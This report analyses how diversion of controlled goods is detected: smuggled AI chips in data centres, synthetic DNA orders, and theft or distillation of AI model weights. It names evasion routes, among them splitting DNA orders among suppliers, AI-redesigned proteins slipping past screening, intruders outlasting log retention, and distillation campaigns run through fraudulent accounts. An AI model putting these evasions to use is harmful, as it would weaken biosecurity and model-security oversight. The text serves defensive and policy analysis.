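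*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats satellite images as a supplement to whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and intelligence work. These three methods need little new technology and could uncover a site that looks like a warehouse. However, Baker, Kulp and colleagues say it is unclear how well whistleblower programmes would work, because this depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A small site has fewer staff who might inform on it, as well as a smaller cooling plant.

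Building a data centre underground would hide it from cameras but not from every sensor. Seismic instruments can pick up vibration from fans and compressors, and other methods can detect the digging. The instruments have to be close to the site, so they are useful for confirming a suspicion but not for searching a country. The operator could also dampen the vibration.

### What does a satellite image say about the chips?

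A buyer of smuggled chips in China may not need to hide a data centre. By 2025 China was building a network of more than 250 AI data centres, according to Strider's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), and diverted chips could go into any of them.

In late 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited use because analysts can't easily determine the type, number or power use of the chips from them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* accepts that the images can't show the chips, but defends their use for checking construction and roughly estimating capacity. The two positions are compatible on whether a site exists, but export controls depend on the type of chip.

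Epoch usually has to infer the type of chip from what the owner is known to have. At Horinger it assumes Huawei chips and estimates 81,000 H100-equivalents from 170 MW of IT power, or 2.1 kilowatts each. Colossus 2 needs less than half as much power per H100-equivalent. With equipment that efficient, the Horinger buildings would hold about 200,000 H100-equivalents and look much the same from above. A site full of smuggled Nvidia chips would also be less conspicuous than one doing the same work with Huawei chips, because it would need less power.

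The owner can be just as uncertain. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes the chips at a 221 MW site in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, as "possibly" owned and used by ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. A report that the AI company DeepSeek will install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at another site in the region came from people familiar with the plans, not from images, according to TechNode (2026).

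### The planned data centres in western China

In July 2025 Bloomberg reported plans to install more than 115,000 Nvidia chips in data centres planned for the deserts of Xinjiang and Qinghai. Its reporters found the plans in investment approvals, tender documents and company filings. According to The Decoder, the chips were H100s and H200s, both restricted models.

Local governments approved 39 projects in the last quarter of 2024. By June 2025, at least seven were under construction or had won tenders to provide AI computing, according to RCR Wireless News' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*. Reporters confirmed the construction site of one data centre on the outskirts of Yiwu County in Xinjiang, according to Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers*.

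Documents were more useful than images here because a buyer has to tell suppliers what to deliver, and an investor may have to tell officials what it plans to build. They also revealed projects too small to stand out in images. 3DTested, a weak source that seems to repeat another outlet's report, puts 80,500 of the chips at Yiwu and the rest across 38 other projects. Those 38 would average about 900 chips each, drawing about 1.3 MW with cooling. One of the larger ones, run by the energy company Nyocor, was to have about 5,000 chips, beginning with 2,000. Only the Yiwu site, at about 110 MW, would clearly have been large enough to find by its cooling.

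The documents were evidence that the companies wanted restricted chips, but not that they had obtained them. They did not include how the companies would get the chips, and American officials doubted that China could obtain so many. Nvidia argued that smuggling was not a workable way to supply large data centres. To show a diversion, investigators would still need evidence that restricted chips had arrived, such as a delivery record or a serial number like the one that exposed the Shanghai rack.

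Even confirming that a Chinese site contains Nvidia chips may not prove diversion, since American rules have allowed some types to be sold in China. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, reported in 2025 that the technology company Tencent had installed H20s, one of the permitted chips, in a facility used to train a large AI model. The think tank thought this very likely breached separate limits on using chips in supercomputers. If so, the chips arrived legally but were diverted through how they were used, which neither customs records nor satellite images would reveal.

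### Mixed sites, small sites and shared training

Diverted chips are hardest to notice when the owner adds them to a lawful data centre. Suppose the operator of a site like Horinger installed 10,000 H100-equivalents of smuggled Nvidia chips alongside its Huawei ones. At Colossus 2's efficiency they would need 8.5 MW, about 5% of the site's IT power and far less than the error in Epoch's estimates. The operator might not have to build anything, because racks in the Horinger area are reportedly only about 76% full.

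Spreading chips over many small sites makes each site harder to find but gives investigators more chances to find one. Suppose a government puts 100,000 H100-equivalents in 100 buildings, and investigators have a 5% chance of finding each building. If the chances are independent, they will almost certainly find at least one. But on average they will find only five, with 5% of the chips, unless one discovery leads to others. If the government put all the chips in a single building, investigators might have a 90% chance of finding them all.

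Whether small sites can replace a large one depends on what the chips are used for. During training, each chip works on part of the data, and the chips repeatedly combine their results. Links between cities are slower than cables within a building, so chips in different cities can waste time waiting for each other. Engineers can reduce the delay by making the chips exchange less data. Koopmanschap and Barten list such low-bandwidth training among the trends that will make limits on computing harder to enforce.

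The evidence on how far this works in practice is thin. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a company blog post, reports that a Chinese network that opened in December 2025 links 40 cities through about 55,000 km of fibre, with a claimed 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. That figure would be remarkable for training a leading model, but a network can also be efficient on tasks that need little communication, so the claim alone isn't good evidence that anyone has trained such a model across distant sites.

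Training one model across several sites would also create a new trace, because traffic that normally stays inside one building would have to travel between them. A foreign intelligence service might notice heavy, regular traffic between two supposed warehouses, though probably not if it ran over a government's own fibre. Sites that only run finished models don't have this problem, because each can hold its own copy of a model and answer users separately. An operator with 1,000 diverted chips in each of ten cities could use them all without linking the sites.

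## What do DNA synthesis records reveal?

A large cluster of diverted chips needs a conspicuous building, but synthetic DNA fits in a small tube, and the laboratory that uses it looks like any other. The best evidence of a diversion comes earlier, when a customer orders a sequence from a manufacturer. The order shows both what the customer wants and who they are, as the Institute for Progress's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* points out.

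Concern about misuse grew after scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis in 2002 (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, 2026). An industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, introduced screening recommendations in 2009, and the US health department followed in 2010 (EBRC, *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem*, 2025).

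Someone can divert synthetic DNA by lying to a manufacturer about who they are or what the DNA is for, by stealing it from a lawful customer, or by using a laboratory's synthesis machine without permission. Manufacturers' records are much better at exposing a false order than a theft from a laboratory.

### What happens to an order

The US health department's current guidance for manufacturers is the *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023), which is voluntary. It comes from ASPR, the part of the department that prepares for health emergencies.

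The manufacturer first compares the order, stretch by stretch, with databases of known sequences. The order contains a sequence of concern if the closest match to any stretch comes from a pathogen or toxin on the government's control lists and harmless organisms don't share that match. Software that flagged every resemblance to a pathogen would raise far more false alarms, because dangerous and harmless organisms share many genes. ASPR also wants manufacturers to start flagging sequences that contribute to disease but don't come from a listed organism.

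The manufacturer verifies the identity of every customer. If the order contains a sequence of concern, staff also check whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. They might ask for the name of the institution's biosafety officer, a research plan or a grant number, or look for the customer's publications. Most flagged orders are probably innocent, since researchers who develop vaccines and diagnostic tests need such sequences.

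If the answers don't resolve the concern, ASPR advises the manufacturer to refuse the order and contact the nearest FBI field office. The authorities can then learn of an attempted diversion before anything leaves the factory, as they can with a pre-export notice for a drug precursor.

Acelas, in *AI to screen DNA orders*, cites a 2015 estimate that following up on flagged orders takes up 87% of the time spent on screening, and says companies report needing several hours for each one. Customers are used to fast service. EBRC says short pieces can arrive within 24 hours in many parts of the world, and gene-length ones in about a week.

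### What manufacturers keep

ASPR recommends keeping the customer's name, organisation and contact details, the sequence ordered, the order and shipment dates, the delivery address and the recipient's name. Manufacturers should also record every match to a sequence of concern, including those they judged harmless, along with any follow-up and the reasons for filling or refusing the order.

They should keep all this for at least three years, and for longer, such as eight years, if that isn't an undue burden. The difference matters because DNA lasts for years in a freezer. A company that follows the three-year minimum could delete the record of a January 2024 order in January 2027, while one that chooses eight years would have it until 2032.

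These records can help with tracing as well as detection. Investigators who recover a piece of DNA can ask manufacturers whether anyone has ordered that sequence. A designer can usually write the same gene in many ways, so an exact match over several hundred letters of designed DNA would be strong evidence that the material descended from that order. A match to a natural gene would be much weaker evidence, because many customers may have ordered it.

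| What happens | What the manufacturer's log shows | What else an investigator would need |
|---|---|---|
| A customer orders under a false identity | The sequence, the false name and a delivery address | Independent checks of the name and address |
| A customer divides an order among companies | Part of the order, which may look ordinary | The other companies' logs |
| A laboratory worker passes on a lawful customer's DNA | A lawful order | The laboratory's own transfer records |
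| Someone makes the DNA on a desktop machine | Nothing | The machine's log |

### Orders divided among several companies

ASPR recommends that manufacturers compare a customer's new order with that customer's earlier ones, but a manufacturer can't see what the customer has bought elsewhere. If a customer splits a dangerous order among several companies and the pieces reveal little separately, each company may screen its piece correctly, and only someone with all the logs could see the danger. European shops that sell chemicals that can be used to make explosives have the same problem when a buyer spreads purchases among them.

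*BioChain*, a proposal for linking DNA synthesis orders, reports that researchers posing as suspicious customers in red-team purchases found that dozens of companies would supply parts of a dangerous sequence, though none of them could see the whole.

The simplest remedy would be a common database to which every manufacturer sent its orders. One objection is that orders contain trade secrets. A drug company's purchases can reveal what it is working on before it has applied for a patent, and it would not want competitors to have a list of them or hackers to be able to steal one. Collecting dangerous sequences in one place is also risky, and ASPR warns manufacturers of desktop machines not to store lists of such sequences in a form that users could extract.

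Privacy-preserving matching tries to find connections between orders without collecting their sequences. Each company would use a secret key to turn the stretches of DNA in an order into codes. The same stretch would always give the same code, but nobody could work backwards from a code to the DNA. The companies would send the codes to a central auditor, who could look for related orders. Whoever held the key could test guesses about what a customer had bought, so dividing it among several organisations would be safer.

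*BioChain* proposes a record of this kind, in which an auditor could link pieces bought by the same customer without seeing the sequences. A machine-learning model would then give the whole set a threat score. Scoring makes secrecy harder, because the model needs numerical summaries of the sequences, which might reveal something about the order. *BioChain* is a self-published prototype, so it is weak evidence that manufacturers could run such a system. Any version would also need good identity checks at every company, or the auditor might not recognise that two orders came from the same customer.

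Cost is the other objection. Suppose, for illustration, that matching raised 1,000 extra alarms a year and each took four hours of staff time at $54 an hour. The total would be $216,000 a year, which is not much for an industry but could matter to a small firm whose competitors did not take part. Even ordinary screening puts companies at a disadvantage to those that don't screen. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the American advocacy group ARI, reports an expert estimate that 20% of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened.

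### Refusals and reports

Even if 80% of DNA synthesis companies screen, a malicious order may have a lower than 80% chance of being checked, because the buyer can choose a company that doesn't screen if outsiders can tell which ones those are. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad and colleagues, 2026) sets targets for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, an organisation that works on biosecurity. The targets are for more than 80% of companies to screen orders and customers, for 90% to identify sequences of concern in realistic red-team tests, and for enough uncertainty that a bad actor can't easily identify the companies that might let an order through.

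That last aim conflicts with publishing test results. A public list of companies that failed would pressure them to improve, but it would also show buyers which companies to approach. A regulator could avoid this by testing companies in secret and publishing only the overall results.

Reports of refused orders may matter as much as the refusals. Suppose 75% of companies would recognise and refuse a dangerous order, and a buyer tries three at random. If the chances are independent, all three refuse only 42% of the time, but at least one refuses 98% of the time. Refusals alone would therefore often fail to stop a persistent buyer. Reports would nearly always alert the authorities if companies sent them, though someone would still have to act quickly enough to stop the buyer.

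### Can software check the customer?

Customer checks are slow and repetitive, so Acelas, Palya and colleagues tested whether AI models could do them. Their 2026 preprint, *Evaluating AI-Assisted Customer Verification for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, describes the experiment, and the blog post *AI-Assisted Customer Screening for DNA Synthesis Orders* (2026) summarises it.

The researchers paired 41 customer profiles with simulated orders for sequences of concern. Five language models then looked for evidence about each customer, including institutional affiliation, email domain, presence on sanctions lists, and relevant publications or patents. Human screeners did the same for comparison.

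The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with access to publication and sanctions databases, passed 90% of the checks, compared with about 80% for the humans. The average cost per customer fell from $14.04 to $1.18, which includes the time a person spent reviewing the AI's report.

The researchers valued staff time at $54 an hour, so $14.04 pays for about 16 minutes' work. Companies report spending several hours on a flagged order, which suggests that the test left out some of the work, such as waiting for customers to reply. Gathering the information cost $0.23 on average, which leaves about $0.95, or roughly one minute, for the human review. The researchers say that a person should make the final decision, but a minute may not be long enough to notice that the AI missed something.

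Models more often failed to flag problems with the email addresses of Chinese customers, partly because researchers in China more often use personal addresses. Access to specialist databases improved most checks, but it worsened the search for a customer's earlier work, because models with that access searched the web less and missed patents and news articles.

The 90% figure measures how accurately the models gathered information about 41 invented cases, not the probability of detecting diversion. A university worker who planned to pass on the DNA could have a genuine affiliation, email address and publication record, so even a perfect check of these would find nothing wrong.

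In separate computer-based tests of sequence screening, published in *Science* in October 2025, some proteins redesigned by AI evaded the screening software, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The researchers did not show that the designs would be dangerous, and screening companies had shipped fixes before the paper appeared. The result is a reason to keep retesting the software, since passing in one year is little evidence that it will catch designs from the next.

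### American rules

In 2024 the White House made screening a condition of federal funding for life sciences research. Recipients had to buy DNA and desktop synthesizers from suppliers that followed a new framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Suppliers vouched for their own compliance, either on a public website or in a statement to the customer and the funding agency, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Manufacturers* (2024). An article in The Scientist, *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, argues that a regulation without audits or consequences is only a voluntary guideline.

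An executive order of May 2025 required officials to revise or replace the framework, and its replacement came on 5 November 2026. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the main changes. Suppliers to federally funded laboratories must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of a DNA sequence, using a system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also keep records for at least eight years, which was the upper end of ASPR's recommendation.

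NIST will also run red-team tests on suppliers and screening systems, which replaces self-certification with an outside check. The screening systems will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities, and suppliers will report concerns they can't resolve. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

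The policy takes full effect in October 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that Drew Endy of Stanford University considers the move to verified screening real progress but doubts that NIST will have enough money. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomes the policy but thinks people could still get around it by splitting orders among suppliers. Suppliers' reports might reveal some of these attempts, but only if a piece of the order raised concern by itself.

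The policy does not cover private laboratories and individuals who receive no federal money. A supplier may screen everyone because it is simpler, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

Congress could close that gap. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741), which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026, would direct the Commerce Department to require synthesis companies to screen orders and customers. It would also create a NIST programme to test biosecurity tools, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). The four provisions the article describes do not set a retention period for logs, a schedule of audits or specific duties for desktop machines, so these would probably depend on Commerce's rules.

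The House has its own bill, H.R. 10197. In November NTI urged Congress to combine the two bills and pass the result early in its next term, which begins in January 2027. NTI wants the law to cover every supplier, including makers of desktop machines, and wants Commerce to issue binding rules within a year of enactment.

### Rules in other countries

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening a legal duty for companies that sell synthetic DNA or desktop synthesisers in the European Union. Because the duty would apply to the sale, it would also cover privately funded buyers. The final text and enforcement by national authorities would determine how long companies had to keep their logs and who audited them.

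China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis companies, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, which warns that customers could order from countries with looser rules. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that access to the American market could persuade foreign companies to adopt screening without a treaty. That incentive is weaker for a company that sells only in its own country. An American investigator might also be unable to search a foreign company's log, even a good one.

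### Desktop synthesisers

A desktop synthesiser makes DNA in the user's laboratory, so no order goes to an outside manufacturer. Unless the machine or a connected service keeps a log, there may be no record of what it made. ASPR recommends that manufacturers build in sequence screening, user accounts and a record of each synthesis. The machines should also report attempts to tamper with them.

The new American policy goes further by requiring machines to refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised and letting them work offline only in limited conditions. But the policy applies to new machines, and manufacturers don't have to replace those already in laboratories, though the government encourages trade-in and buy-back schemes. 王 reports that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University thinks people could still misuse the older machines.

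Manufacturers can also monitor older machines through sales of supplies. Some of these machines work only with their manufacturer's chemicals, and ASPR advises those manufacturers to vet anyone who buys refills, even if nobody vetted them when they bought the machine. Each refill order, like each new purchase of a precursor, is another chance to notice something wrong. Manufacturers don't get this chance with machines that run on widely available chemicals.

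### After the tube arrives

Making DNA uses up chemicals, and an order for it leaves a record, as an order for a drum of precursor does. Once delivered, however, the DNA can be copied, much like a computer file. Bacteria can carry it and copy it each time they divide, so a laboratory can grow a large supply from a tiny sample.

A stock count is therefore unlikely to reveal a theft. If a laboratory has ten tubes of a DNA construct and a worker takes a drop from one, the count is still ten. If the worker takes a whole tube, a colleague can fill a replacement from the remaining stock, and the count returns to ten. Nobody would need to falsify the records, because laboratories routinely make more DNA for legitimate reasons.

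Lawful sharing also makes DNA harder to trace. ASPR advises researchers to verify anyone they give a sequence of concern to and to keep a record of the transfer for at least three years, but it doesn't ask them to tell the original manufacturer. After three transfers, an investigator might have to obtain records from four laboratories, and a missing record at any of them could stop the trace.

Border checks add little. American customs officers can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard protocols for identifying it, and unlabelled synthetic DNA looks like a routine sample, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*.

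### Can a design reveal its laboratory?

If the records fail, the sequence itself may contain a clue to its origin. Genetic engineers combine a gene with other parts, such as sequences that switch it on and markers that show which cells have taken it up. Laboratories tend to reuse parts they already have, and the combination can be distinctive even when each part is common, much as a set of impurities can distinguish one production method from another.

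Nielsen and Voigt (2018), in *Deep learning to predict the lab-of-origin of engineered DNA*, trained a neural network on more than 42,000 sequences from 2,230 laboratories. The sequences came from Addgene, a non-profit that stores DNA constructs and distributes them to researchers. The network's top prediction was the correct laboratory 48% of the time, and the correct laboratory was among its top ten predictions 70% of the time.

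*A machine learning toolkit for genetic engineering attribution to facilitate biosecurity* (Alley et al., 2020) correctly identified the laboratory behind a DNA design 70% of the time, from more than 1,300 candidates. The best entries in a later public competition did about ten percentage points better. Random guessing would succeed less than 0.1% of the time, so the designs clearly contain a good deal of information about who made them.

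These figures probably overstate how well the methods would do in a criminal investigation. The researchers tested them on constructs that laboratories had openly deposited, and a model can only attribute DNA to laboratories in its training data. If a secret laboratory made the DNA, the model might attribute it to the most similar innocent one. Investigators using impurity profiles face the same risk when the real factory is missing from their reference samples.

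Short fragments and exact copies of natural genes also reveal little about who made them, because they contain too few design choices to analyse. A construct designed by AI software may reflect the software's typical patterns more than any laboratory's. A Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense article, quoted in Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*, warns that AI could design agents that escape existing attribution methods, and concludes that the United States is still not fully ready to determine who was responsible for a biological attack.

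Even a correct answer may not identify the person who diverted the DNA. The thief could have taken it from any laboratory that had received it, just as a diverted chemical could have come from any customer who bought from the same batch. Investigators could use the result to decide whose transfer records to read first.

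## Why does copying model weights or data leave so little trace?

Someone who steals a drop of DNA solution usually has to grow more of it before it is much use, but someone who copies a file of model weights has the whole model at once. Copying leaves little trace because it takes nothing from the owner, every copy is identical to the original, further copies cost almost nothing, and no border official or carrier handles them. These reasons are broadly true, but they mostly apply after the file has left. The owner still has a chance to notice while the thief is opening the file and sending it out.

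### What each step removes

Copying leaves the original in place, so a stock count can't reveal the loss, as with Ding's uploads from Google. A count can reveal extra copies, though. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American think tank RAND advises AI companies to keep all copies of their weights on a limited number of monitored systems. If a company does this, an extra copy on an employee's computer is a sign of diversion. A search of the company's network could find that copy, but not one that had already left the network.

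A recovered copy shows whose model it is more firmly than an impurity profile can show which factory made a chemical, because copies are identical and the owner only has to compare two files. But every authorised copy would match equally well, so the comparison can't show which one the thief copied, or when. Owners can avoid this problem by making each copy different, with watermarks or planted records.

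Because further copies are almost free, the thief never has to come back, and the owner may get only one chance to notice.

No carrier handles the file, so there is no customs form with a mismatched price like the one for Kezhan's "storage chassis". However, the computer that held the file can record who opened it and how much data left the machine, and the service that received the file may also keep records. Ding sent his copies to an account on Google's own cloud service, so Google, the victim, ran both the computers that held the files and the service that received them.

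### How long a terabyte takes to leave

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte. Network speeds are in bits per second, and a byte is eight bits, so the time to send a file is

t = 8 × size in bytes ÷ speed in bits per second

Copying a terabyte at 1 gigabit per second, a common office network speed, takes 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁹ = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At 10 megabits per second, it takes about 9 days.

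| Outbound speed | 1 terabyte (a trillion parameters) | 70 gigabytes (70 billion parameters) | 20 megabytes (a folder of documents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 9 minutes | Under a second |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 1.6 hours | 2 seconds |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 16 hours | 16 seconds |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 6.5 days | 3 minutes |

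RAND considers the size of the largest models an advantage for defenders, because it makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. An owner can set an alarm for large outflows and limit how fast data leaves the systems that hold the weights. The limit only has to slow a transfer enough that someone has time to notice and stop it.

A language model's ordinary output is small. Suppose a group of servers answers 1,000 people at once and sends each person 50 tokens (words or fragments of words) a second. A token is about four bytes of text, so the total output is about 1.6 megabits per second. If the owner capped the servers at that speed, sending out a terabyte would take 58 days.

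A service with a million people reading at once would need 1.6 gigabits per second, enough to copy a terabyte in less than an hour and a half. Images and video need far more capacity than text. A single cap on the whole service's outgoing data would do little to protect a popular model. Separate caps for each group of servers would work better, because an intruder would need to control many groups to copy the data faster.

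At the fourth of its five security levels, RAND calls for limits on output speed that are built into the hardware, so that an intruder who controls the software can't remove them. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed strongly about these limits. Some thought they would be extremely useful and barely affect legitimate users, while others thought they would be ineffective and very disruptive. Judging by the arithmetic, the first group is more likely right about servers that only return text, and the second about research clusters, where engineers move whole models between machines as part of their work.

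Caps do not protect documents, as the table's last column shows. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) explain in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that the methods behind a model are harder to guard than its weights, because they are spread across code, documents and people's memories. An employee can give one away in conversation or by leaving it on a screen. A laboratory that obtained a rival's one-year lead in methods might need only a third of the computing to reach the same performance, because better methods halved the computing needed about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

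Training data is bulkier than model weights, though a copy of it is weaker evidence of theft. RAND repeats a rumour that the data for OpenAI's GPT-4 came to more than 10 terabytes, which would take at least 22 hours to send at 1 gigabit per second. But developers often collect such data from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, so a rival that holds much of the same text may have got it lawfully too.

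### What an access log can show

Even the lowest of RAND's five security levels includes a log of which account opened the weights and when. The log helps only if a person or program picks out the improper entry among the proper ones.

Suppose 500 employees can open the weights and each does so twice a day, creating 365,000 log entries a year. If a program wrongly flags one legitimate entry in 1,000, the security staff will get about one false alarm a day, and an alarm from a real theft would be mixed in with them. If only 20 employees had access, there would be about 15 false alarms a year, and the staff could investigate each one thoroughly. Some of the experts RAND interviewed insisted weights can't be secure unless a company cuts the number of people with access to the low tens. Others said such a cut was unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified.

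At RAND's third security level, which should stop most criminal groups and insiders, staff can work with the weights only through a software interface that makes copying harder. This could partly resolve the disagreement, because most work doesn't require reading out the whole file. An attempt to do so through the interface would be unusual, and a program could flag it with few false alarms.

The fourth level uses hardware to protect the logs, because an intruder who controls a system might otherwise erase the evidence. It also requires the company to try to steal its own weights, with automated and manual tests. This is like removing a drum to check whether an inventory count would reveal the loss. With enough trials, the company could estimate its probability of detecting a theft, but only for the kinds of theft its testers thought of.

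Logs can help convict an insider even if nobody was reading them at the time. Some record of Ding's uploads must have survived for prosecutors to charge him over them, but investigators may have looked for it only after a tip from elsewhere.

### How long intruders stay unnoticed

Outsiders have to break into the network before they can copy anything. In its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, covers the cases it investigated in 2025. The median intruder was inside the victim's network for 14 days before anyone noticed, up from 11 days the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Koreans who get remote IT jobs under false identities.

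Copying out a terabyte under a cap of 10 megabits per second takes 9 days, so the median intruder would have time to finish. To make the transfer last 122 days, the owner would have to lower the cap to about 0.76 megabits per second, less than half of what the 1,000 readers in the earlier example need. A cap alone is therefore a weak defence against spies. But most of the intruders in Mandiant's cases probably never had to move a terabyte, and days of steady outflow should be easier to notice than someone reading email.

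Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of Mandiant's cases, up from 43% in 2024. Outsiders told them in 34%, and the attackers told them in the other 14%. Attackers usually announce themselves to demand money, which is why their share rises to 44% for ransomware. Someone who wants to use a stolen model quietly has no reason to tell its owner. Excluding the cases that attackers announced, victims found about 60% themselves, and outsiders reported the rest.

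Intrusions that outsiders reported had lasted a median of 25 days, against nine for those that victims found themselves, according to a summary of Mandiant's findings on longform.social. Outsiders are left to find the intrusions that victims missed, so the longer median doesn't mean that outsiders are slow. These figures also leave out intrusions that nobody has discovered, so the true median is probably longer.

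A company that discovers an intruder may still not learn whether the intruder copied the weights. Mandiant reports that intrusions involving one hidden program, BRICKSTORM, lasted 393 days on average, while companies typically keep logs for 90 days. If an intruder copied a file on day 10 of a 393-day intrusion, the company would delete the log entry on day 100, 293 days before it discovered the intrusion. Without that entry, the company may have to assume that the intruder copied the file and tell its customers so.

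Some intruders also clear the logs as they go. Mandiant advises companies to send log entries to separate storage immediately, keep them for longer, and set an alert for any log that stops unexpectedly. Keeping the logs for the weights longer would cost very little. If each entry in the earlier example took 200 bytes, a year of entries would fill 73 megabytes, less than a ten-thousandth of the space the model takes up. An AI company could easily keep these entries for the eight years that American rules will require of DNA suppliers.

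### Leaks that the copier made public

In 2024 RAND counted one known case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports about Meta and Mistral, a French AI company. The Verge reported in March 2023 that Meta's language model LLaMA had "leaked online", and GamesBeat reported in January 2024 that Mistral's chief executive had confirmed a leak of a model that came close to GPT-4.

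Someone who copies model weights and posts them on the internet gives up secrecy, because the owner can see them too. Detection then takes little skill, but it comes too late to be much use. RAND notes that securing particular copies of a model no longer has any value once the model is publicly available. It is unclear from either headline whether the company had noticed anything before the leak became news, so publication may have been the only signal.

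These leaks are poor evidence of how often people copy weights. The press would have nothing to report about someone who copied a model and kept it for private use, so the public record will always overrepresent leaks like these. Ding did not publish the files he took, and investigators still found out. But he took documents rather than weights, and he left records on his employer's systems.

### Copying a model by asking it questions

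A company can also imitate a model without access to its weights. In distillation, a developer sends questions to a strong model, collects the answers, and trains a weaker model on them. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Distillation becomes contentious when a company uses a competitor's model this way against the terms of service.

Distillation leaves far more evidence than copying a file, because the model's owner handles every request. Like a DNA manufacturer, the owner has records of the customer's account, payments and requests.

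In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, accused three Chinese companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | How Anthropic linked the accounts to the company |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Shared payment methods and synchronised timing linked the accounts; request metadata led to individual researchers |
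| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata and infrastructure; the timing fitted its public product plans |

Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, which a busy programmer might also make, so checking accounts one at a time would have revealed little. Anthropic says the pattern emerged across accounts, when variations of the same request for one narrow skill arrived tens of thousands of times. Resellers made this pattern harder to see. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

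Detection can also come early enough to be useful. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still going on, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. An owner whose weights have been stolen can't watch what the thief does next in this way. Anthropic doesn't say when any of the campaigns began, so it is unknown how long detection took.

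According to Lawfare, OpenAI and Google also said in February that others had distilled their models, and Google described an attack of 100,000 queries to its Gemini model. The companies' counts aren't comparable, because one may report a single campaign while another may report a total.

In September the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory about the copying of American models, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies that Anthropic had accused. According to the agencies, the six had extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

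A limit on outbound data would not have stopped any of this. A billion tokens of text is only about 4 gigabytes, and the service exists to send text to customers. The agencies instead advise companies to monitor customer behavior. The warning signs include round-the-clock use, new subscriptions that reach their maximum almost immediately, groups of accounts that act together, and sudden changes in identifying details, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

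An honest company that runs automated software all night would show some of the same signs. The agencies suggest that developers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, and Help Net Security adds that developers can switch such customers to weaker models without telling them. An honest customer suspected by mistake would get worse answers without learning why. The developer might not learn of its mistake either, because a customer who doesn't know about the switch can't appeal it.

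### How strong are the distillation claims?

Anthropic says it has high confidence in its attributions and that, in some cases, other companies saw the same actors on their own platforms. But it didn't publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check its conclusions. It also competes with the companies it accuses, and it uses the findings to argue for chip export controls, which it already supported. The agencies' advisory makes the claims more credible, though how much more depends on whether the agencies had their own evidence or relied on the developers' logs.

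The advisory's dates are also inconsistent. NSA, CISA and FBI say that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after R1 came out, so the list can't all be evidence of how DeepSeek trained the original R1. The agencies may be counting later versions of DeepSeek's models, or they may have merged two periods.

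The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data DeepSeek obtained by distillation. This is a fair objection if much of the data came from American models, but Anthropic's count for DeepSeek is the smallest of the three, at about 1% of the exchanges. That count covers only Anthropic's models, and exchanges can differ greatly in value, so it doesn't show how much DeepSeek gained.

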